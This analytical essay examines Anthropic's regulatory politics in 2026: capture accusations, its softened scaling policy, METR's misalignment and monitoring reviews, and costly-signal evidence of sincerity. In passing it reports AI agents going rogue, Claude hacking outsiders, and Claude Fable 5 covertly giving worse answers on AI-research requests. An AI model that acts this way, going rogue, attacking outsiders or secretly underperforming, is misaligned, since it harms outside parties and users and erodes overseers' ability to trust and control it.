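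These interests explain why Sacks would dislike AI regulation, but not why he picked Anthropic. An investor in startups has just as much reason to object when OpenAI asks for a licensing agency, and Musk was so hostile to OpenAI that he had sued it. Investments would explain the choice of target only if the accusers had more money at stake against Anthropic than against its larger rivals, and nobody has shown that they do.

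### When OpenAI asked for rules too

If the critics' real objection was to companies seeking regulation, they should have criticized OpenAI when it did the same, but OpenAI gave them little reason to in the first half of 2026. Its April paper on how to prepare for superintelligence drew the opposite complaint. Critics called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to the headline of *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026). Nicastro praised the deregulatory parts and disliked the redistribution in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (2026), written for Reason. In June, Altman planned to argue against compulsory government approval of AI models and to ask Congress for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He had dropped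 the licensing idea that made him a target in 2023.

In July, OpenAI faced the charge too, over open-weight models. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, argued that the government should deliberately create regulatory uncertainty around Chinese ones. He retracted this after objections from LeCun and the investor Martin Casado, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning officials about open models, and that critics including Sacks thought closer scrutiny of such models could amount to regulatory capture.

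The two companies soon took different positions again. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argued for open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, which joined late. Google also signed. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that the company had never called for a ban and that less capable open models were "a public good". Reports that same week quoted Sacks as saying on his podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He was objecting to the claim that Chinese open models were tainted by stolen intellectual property, although OpenAI had also warned about distillation.

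Altman then changed position, saying on 29 July that he supported legislation to slow AI development, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue (Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026)). Within a month Sacks was attacking a plan, supported by both Altman and Amodei, for an AI agency modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He argued that the agency would in practice require approval before release and would protect established firms, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). In September, when both chief executives wanted a slowdown, Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic by name not to use it to seek regulatory protection, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国总统科技顾问委员会主席炮轰 OpenAI、Anthropic* (2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), on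 the conservative site Townhall, presented this as a challenge to the whole industry.

Critics with no attachment to Trump also grouped Anthropic with its competitors. Two days after Sacks's post, Noah warned in the *New Republic* against leaving AI regulation to either Anthropic or OpenAI. The magazine had argued in June that Amodei and Altman both gain when people believe that only they understand their products well enough to regulate them. In October the technology writer Brian Merchant dismissed Anthropic's draft bill as a bad joke and rejected every other AI company's proposals too (Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*).

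Sacks accused the leading labs of regulatory capture in 2023, Anthropic in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI together in 2026. These targets roughly match the companies that were asking for rules at the time. That makes a purely personal or partisan grudge less likely, as does his criticism of OpenAI, whose president was Trump's most generous super PAC donor. But it also makes the accusation less informative. If Sacks sees capture whenever a leading lab supports a binding rule, a listener learns from his accusation only that Anthropic supported one, which the company never hid.

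The accusation fell unevenly on the three companies. OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, was also asking for regulation when the Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Google drew less of this criticism than Anthropic or OpenAI, probably because it had asked for less regulation.

The personal abuse was more one-sided. Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing, and Kahn wrote in June 2026 that no other technology company had faced such attacks from Trump's officials. Anthropic's politics and its refusal to flatter the president explain the attacks better than its policy proposals do, since OpenAI later backed several of the same ideas and was not treated this way.

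## Safety advocates' opposite criticism

Sacks accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of AI to win regulation. Many people who work on AI safety instead think the danger is real and that Anthropic is adding to it by building ever stronger models and loosening its own safety rules under competitive pressure.

### The promise not to push the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

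Critics say Anthropic's leaders promised more than this in private. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, argued in November 2025 that the leaders had repeatedly given early investors, employees and others the impression that Anthropic would release only second-best models. In the best-known example, Dustin Moskovitz reportedly understood from Amodei that no Anthropic launch would advance the frontier much.

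Nobody has published a written promise of this kind, and Anthropic told some investors something very different. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a pitch deck in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best AI at the time. Anthropic also predicted in the deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic may have told different people different things, or its leaders may have changed their minds as they raised more money. There is good evidence that people's expectations were disappointed, but less that Anthropic deliberately deceived them.

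When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it said the model beat its rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on most common benchmarks. GPT-4 was a year old by then, so a defender could still say that Anthropic was only keeping up. Later releases rule out that defence. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as the world's best coding model, and in April 2026 it considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, five points above the previous record. That is roughly four months of progress at the earlier rate of about 14 points a year. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about matched that score.

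### From a pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required, and Anthropic would stop developing and deploying if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

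The promise always had exceptions, and Anthropic widened them over time. The 2023 version let the company loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development threatened catastrophe. By 2025 the policy also said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the company removed some sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand.

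Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not agreed about the risks as Anthropic had once hoped. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

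Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes a narrower promise, in an appendix on competitors, to delay the company's work if Anthropic both has a significant lead over its rivals and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Otherwise the policy relies mostly on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

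Anthropic's argument has some force, since OpenAI or Google could still build an equally dangerous model if Anthropic paused alone. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some said employees had explicitly told them that the policy bound the company. Anthropic did announce the change openly, and it had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so "abandoned" is a fairer description than "violated", though the difference may not comfort people who had relied on the promise.

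The remaining promise depends on Anthropic's own judgment. By September 2026 the company probably led the field, which might satisfy the first condition. The second would still be unmet as long as Anthropic considered its models safe enough.

### Calvin's list and some older complaints

In March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary safety commitments it made at the Biden White House. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a reference to them. The removal didn't show that the company had dropped the commitments.

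Samin also accused Anthropic of lobbying against strong regulation, which its 2024 letter on SB 1047 partly bears out. He doubted that its governance would hold up under pressure, and the founders and employees together can indeed overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and released them from those agreements. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful models, would oppose Anthropic's work even if the company had kept every promise.

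Calvin made a more current case in October 2026, after Anthropic's draft bill leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists his nine complaints and summarises Amodei's reply. Four concern speed:

- Anthropic has its own team designing AI chips.
- It has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power.
- It spends heavily on computing power to accelerate its own AI research.
- Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks.

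Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for the industry to slow down. That is true, but it does little to answer critics who object to the ordinary business itself. Anthropic uses Claude to build the next Claude, a practice he now wants the law to limit.

Two more complaints concerned changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and a weaker document that Anthropic wrote alongside it, which Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better: the draft bill, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. In the letter, which it later walked back, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.

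### The departures of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his public statement, in which he said AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Curi and Caputo reported that he gave up his equity to leave.

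Coxon also contradicted Sacks directly, writing that the fear "is not a marketing stunt", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that many executives and senior researchers choose calmer words for the press than they use in private. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders have been understating their fears in public.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. That estimate is his own judgment, and no experiment can confirm it. He had already expressed the worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay published under his username, evhub (2025). In it he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about future ones. He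 first wrote the essay for his colleagues, not for lawmakers or customers.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

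Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, and he did not disown the critics. Lansing suspects he could hardly deny the danger when the company's draft stock market filing described it. But his call for an industry-wide slowdown went well beyond what the filing required.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026) argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He rejected the argument that the United States must beat China to self-improving AI, and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to get there first. He said no country or company was ready to build AI safely.

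Bengio admitted that employees have good reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also had an interest in persuading them to leave, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and told readers it needed people like them. Whether his advice would reduce the danger depends on who replaces the people who leave. Losing safety staff could make matters worse if they can delay a dangerous release, but it might slow a reckless project if they mostly make it look responsible. Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own part safe, which suggests that staying had not given them much influence over the pace.

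### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has examined Anthropic's safety claims several times. In its earlier review, METR (2026), the organization judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research.

The October review covered a different danger, that a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident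 that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This finding supports the safety critics more than the phrase "low risk" implies. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, Anthropic reduces the margin of safety every time it makes them more capable. The finding also gives some support to people who think the present danger is overstated, though Anthropic itself had said the risk was low.

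The October review had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report, without inspecting the company's systems themselves. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that from 15 October six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold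 for automated research. Anthropic had revised that threshold since its previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which would be an equally sensible reason whether the company was worried about a race or protecting its trade secrets.

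METR's independence has limits too, and Benton was about to join it straight from Anthropic. But METR's reviewers have twice told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, so they don't simply approve whatever the company sends them.

### Do rivals follow?

Amodei still argues that others would build powerful AI anyway and that the Race to the Top raises their standards. He told Calvin that this is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. It is plausible that others would build it anyway, but AI might still have advanced more slowly without Anthropic. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, so his case depends on whether rivals copy enough of Anthropic's safety work to offset that acceleration.

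The published safety policy is the best example. OpenAI released its own about three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI says such frameworks became a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, because METR had helped develop the idea and the British government had asked companies for such policies before its 2023 AI summit. The timing is consistent with imitation, but also with several companies responding to the same pressure.

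Outside evaluation gives similar evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part at the same time in an assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. This shows that the practice had spread, but not who spread it. Altman's same-day promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is clearer evidence of imitation. Amodei's story about job candidates who persuade rival companies to improve is hard to check without knowing which candidates or practices he means.

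Rivals can also copy the wrong things. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, an exception much like the one in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and within five months OpenAI and Google had released programming agents that worked similarly. Nobody has measured whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities. On the present evidence, Anthropic has probably improved what its rivals publish and whom they allow to check their work, but little suggests that its example made any of them slow down.

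### A company that wants rules it can live with

The safety critics' case fits badly with the idea that Anthropic wants the strictest possible rules so that rivals will fail to meet them. A company with that plan would have little reason to drop its own promise to pause, since it could have asked legislators to require the same of everyone. Anthropic softened the promise when it became expensive, and softened several of its own proposals in its leaked draft bill.

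The case fits much better with a company that wants rules it can accept. Under SB 53, large developers can revise their safety frameworks if they publish the changes and the reasons. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. If he is right, Anthropic could break its better-known policy without breaking the framework that the law enforces.

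A more sympathetic explanation for the same behaviour is that a company may sincerely believe both that everyone should slow down and that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. Such a company would abandon a unilateral pause and then lobby for a compulsory one, which is roughly what Anthropic did between February and November 2026. The critics reply that the law Anthropic now wants may never pass, while the company's models get stronger every few months.

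## Costly actions as evidence of motive

Amodei answers people who doubt Anthropic's motives partly by pointing to what the company has sacrificed. In his November 2026 essay, he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, to act in line with its mission. A sincere company would make such sacrifices, but so would a calculating one that valued people's trust more than what it gave up.

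### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence explained when a sacrifice is informative in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using hiring as his example. An employer cannot tell good workers from poor ones but can see how much education each has. A poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs a poor worker 1 but a good worker only 0.5, perhaps because good workers find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

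Suppose "enough" means 1.5 units. A poor worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying, so poor workers don't study. A good worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so good workers do. The employer can now tell them apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If 0.8 units were enough, poor workers would gain by studying too, and the employer could no longer use education to tell them apart.

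The same reasoning applies to a company that claims to care about safety. Let C be the cost of a sacrifice, G the commercial gain from the trust it earns, and V the value that a sincere company places on the safety itself. A strategic company, one that cares only about profit, makes the sacrifice when G is greater than C. A sincere company makes it when G + V is greater than C. The sacrifice therefore separates the two only if

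G < C < G + V

A large cost is not enough to establish motive, because the gain may be larger. Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. But Anthropic sells to the same customers and lobbies the same legislators year after year, so its gain from a good reputation could be large. In 2024 Clark said the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money", and Amodei's November essay credits responsible practices with attracting recruits and sometimes customers. If they are right, a strategic company would often behave safely too.

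### The CSET report

In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI. They defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. They described four kinds, a classification that comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

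- **Tying hands:** making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the outset, for example for testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** committing to pay later, for example for continuing checks on AI systems.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the outset for something that may earn the money back, such as models that are easier to interpret.

"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 report co-written by Helen Toner, cites Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. It classes the lost revenue as an installment cost, meaning one that Anthropic could not offset over time, and interprets the delay as an attempt to promote cautious norms, not to win a larger market share later. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious commercial reason to flatter a competitor, and Sam Altman,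 OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the report was dangerous to the company. But if the delay later helped Anthropic attract staff, investors and customers, those gains offset part of the cost.

### Putting numbers on a signal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a gain in reputation weakens a signal. In its odds form,

new odds = old odds × (chance that a sincere company would do it ÷ chance that a strategic company would do it)

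Suppose a reader thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If a sincere company would take some costly action 60 percent of the time and a strategic one 20 percent of the time, seeing Anthropic take it moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of sincerity, or a probability of 75 percent. If the action cost the same but earned so much goodwill that a strategic company would take it 50 percent of the time, the odds would be only 1.2 to 1, or about 55 percent.

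These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The formula is still useful for judging a long list of sacrifices. Six actions that each multiplied the odds by 1.2 would together multiply them by about 3, but only if they were independent. If a single plan to build a reputation for safety explains all six, the sixth adds very little evidence beyond the first.

### The delayed release of Claude

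In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for *Time*, that Amodei chose to do more safety testing instead of releasing it because he feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, though he thought the world had gained a few months.

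A signal's strength depends on what the sender expected to lose, not what it actually lost. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Amodei can hardly have expected to give up billions. But he had reason to think a release would bring fame and investment, and a company little more than a year old could not count on a second chance at either.

Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, and that this reputation had mostly lasted. But delaying in order to earn that reputation would have been a strange gamble, because it meant giving up a likely success for admiration that might never come. A more plausible selfish motive is worry that an unfinished chatbot would embarrass the company. The delay is fairly good evidence that the people running Anthropic in 2022 meant what they said.

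### The end of sales to Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls this the first public move by a major American AI company to exclude customers because of who owned them. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports an Anthropic executive's estimate that the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent of the company's annualised revenue at the time.

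By February 2026, Amodei estimated the loss at several hundred million dollars, according to the Free Press Journal. Both figures come from Anthropic. The closest thing to an outside estimate comes from a lawyer quoted by TRT World, who thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest.

*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) names Ant Group and ByteDance among the companies that reportedly got around the ban by using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Anthropic presumably still earned money from some of that use, so the ban may have cost it less than it said. It then worked harder to detect such customers, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only the credit for a ban. The policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 still excludes companies controlled from China, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic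 Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

A strategic company might have imposed the same ban. Anthropic was asking Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and selling Claude to Chinese companies would have undermined its argument. The ban also makes it harder to copy Claude through distillation. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) notes that in June 2026 Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of copying Claude on a massive scale. But Hughes's *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (2025) reports that the company expected to lose some of the business to competitors, and no large American rival had adopted the same rule.

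### The lost Pentagon work

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose put more than the contract at risk. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026. The larger danger was the designation Hegseth had threatened, which could drive away every company that did business with the military. He made that threat two days before Amodei refused, so Amodei knew the likely cost.

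Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue might be at risk from Defense Department work alone. He thought the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard. Rao was asking the court to block the designation, which gave him a reason to estimate high. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, said several defence contractors had already begun moving to other AI suppliers, but did not estimate the loss.

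Anthropic gained customers elsewhere. The day after Trump's order, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some users were boycotting OpenAI over its own Pentagon contract, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER that free users had grown by more than 60 percent since January and paid subscribers had more than doubled (*Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*).

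The dispute cannot explain all of that growth. Claude had already entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled between February and May, so any loss from the designation was too small to prevent very fast growth, though sales might have grown faster without it.

The threat to Anthropic was explicit, and Amodei could not have counted on a boycott of his main competitor. A strategic company would probably have signed. But OpenAI's chief executive said that his company's agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force (Fox Business' *OpenAI reaches Pentagon agreement as Trump orders Anthropic off federal systems*). Amodei may therefore have hoped to get acceptable terms by holding out. Even so, he kept refusing after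 the deadline had made the consequences clear.

The refusal showed that Anthropic would accept losses to keep Claude out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Spence noted that the same qualification can be informative for one kind of job and useless for another. Similarly, the refusal is direct evidence only about Anthropic's position on those two uses. It makes its leaders' other professed principles somewhat more believable, but it does not directly test whether they expect AI to cause a catastrophe or want fair rules for competitors.

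### Mythos, suppliers and the waiting period

Anthropic's other sacrifices are weaker evidence. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Holding the model back must have cost some sales, though Anthropic has published no figure. It also brought the company a great deal of publicity and avoided the lawsuits that might have followed if criminals had used the model. The sacrifice was also brief, because about two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. It did so just over a week after filing confidentially for its stock market listing. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was by then confident in its new safeguards. Better safeguards are a good reason to release a model, but a company acting strategically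 could have followed the same timetable.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points to a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release in full, then published it in stages. Clark argued publicly for that decision, and Amodei had led the team that built the model. A sceptic may conclude that both men had learned how much attention a dangerous model attracts. The episode also shows that they were willing to withhold a model two years before they had Anthropic to promote.

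Amodei also told the podcast that Anthropic's stance on chip policy had made some of its own suppliers "very angry". Anthropic needs their chips, so it took a real risk, but no supplier is known to have retaliated. Export controls restrict Nvidia's sales to China, yet Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing. Google, which opposed the Massachusetts testing rules that Anthropic supported, also bought more shares. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well, so a company acting strategically had a reason to support the controls even if its suppliers objected.

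The 14-day wait and the six-week training delay of November 2026 are too recent for their cost to have been measured. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic sells about $7.7 billion of AI services in six weeks. If the training delay eventually cost it 1 percent of that, a guess used here to give a sense of scale, the loss would be about $77 million. Anthropic can end either measure when it likes, and both help its case for a law that would bind its rivals.

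Even so, costly actions are better evidence of motive than a call for others to slow down, which Anthropic can make without giving anything up. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that one such call, in June, came only days after the confidential filing.

### Comparing the sacrifices

| Action | Cost | Did Anthropic reverse it? | Main offsetting benefit | Evidence of sincerity |
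|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release of Claude, 2022 | Perhaps billions in hindsight (Perrigo) | Yes, after ChatGPT appeared, but too late to regain the lead | Trust among people who work on AI safety | Fairly strong |
| End of sales to Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Hundreds of millions of dollars (Anthropic) | No | Less copying, and a more consistent case for chip controls | Moderate |
| Refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Hundreds of millions to several billion dollars at risk (Anthropic) | No | A surge of new users, which was hard to foresee | Strong, mainly on military use |
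| Restricted access to Mythos, 2026 | Unknown | Yes, after about two months | Publicity and less risk of lawsuits | Weak |
| Support for rules that suppliers opposed | None visible | Not on chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors | Weak |
| Waiting period and training delay, 2026 | Unknown, probably small | Not yet | A stronger case for binding rivals | Weak so far |

The Pentagon refusal is closest to the 3 to 1 example, and the last three rows are closer to 1.2 to 1. Nearly all the cost figures come from Anthropic, and the company also chooses which of its sacrifices to publicise.

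Past sacrifices also become weaker evidence of motive over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a country with very powerful AI could reassure its adversaries, and identifies two difficulties that apply equally to a company. First, a sacrifice that seems large today may be trivial compared with what the country could gain later, so an aggressive country might behave well until it had enough to gain by acting aggressively. Second, the country's character can change as new leaders take over or existing ones change their minds. Anthropic had 50 employees when it held back Claude. It is now worth about $1.5 trillion, and its founders have far more to gain from abandoning restraint.

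### Choices that point the other way

A fair assessment of Anthropic's motives includes the sacrifices it declined to make. It sought investment from the Gulf although Amodei expected that doing so would enrich dictators, and it dropped its general promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* says critics took the dropped promise as proof that even the most cautious labs give up safety when competition intensifies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had warned in Perrigo's profile that voluntary commitments like this one "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

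Bayes' rule also applies to evidence against sincerity. If a sincere company had a 40 percent chance of dropping the promise and a strategic company had a 60 percent chance, a reader who had reached odds of 3 to 1 in favour of sincerity should go back to 2 to 1.

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Within three days, Anthropic had abandoned one commitment and accepted a government ban to keep another. It may have done so because keeping the first would have put the company at greater risk. Losing the Pentagon's business was painful, but Anthropic could survive it. A long pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers when, as Fortune (2026) noted, it did not expect a profit for some time and depended on investors' patience.

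In the rest of the record, too, Anthropic has given up particular customers, contracts and launch dates, but it has not knowingly given up its position at the frontier. A strategic company would behave this way, and so would a sincere one that believed, as Amodei says he does, that it can do more for safety from the frontier. The pattern therefore barely changes the odds that Anthropic is sincere.

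### What sincerity leaves open

Proof that Anthropic believes its warnings would not show whether the warnings are true or whether the rules it wants are fair. Perrigo reports that Amodei flatly rejected the capture charge and denied that much of what Anthropic advocated would benefit large companies. That denial is about the effects of the rules, so no sacrifice by Anthropic can confirm it, but anyone can test it by reading the bills and working out who would pay.

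Sincere people also tend to see their own methods as the most responsible, so Anthropic's leaders could honestly favour a law that costs their company less than it costs its rivals. An analysis from Fudan University interprets Amodei's account of Anthropic's support for the California, New York and Illinois laws as a way of showing investors the advantage of early compliance, but the account could be sincere even if it also gave investors a reason to buy shares.

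The two motives can lead to the same action, as the limits on Claude Fable 5 illustrate. Fortune reports that Anthropic disclosed, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, that the model would quietly give worse answers to requests it recognised as cutting-edge AI development. AI researchers and developers objected within hours. A company afraid of AI that speeds up AI research might well impose such a limit, but the limit would also hamper competitors who used Claude in their own research.

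Costly actions may even make regulatory capture easier. Perrigo writes that when Amodei testified to the Senate in 2023, many people in AI safety found him more credible than Altman, because Anthropic had held back Claude. Legislators who trust a company are likely to examine its proposals less closely. A sincere company with a mistaken or self-serving idea of good regulation could therefore have more influence on legislation than a cynical company that legislators distrust.
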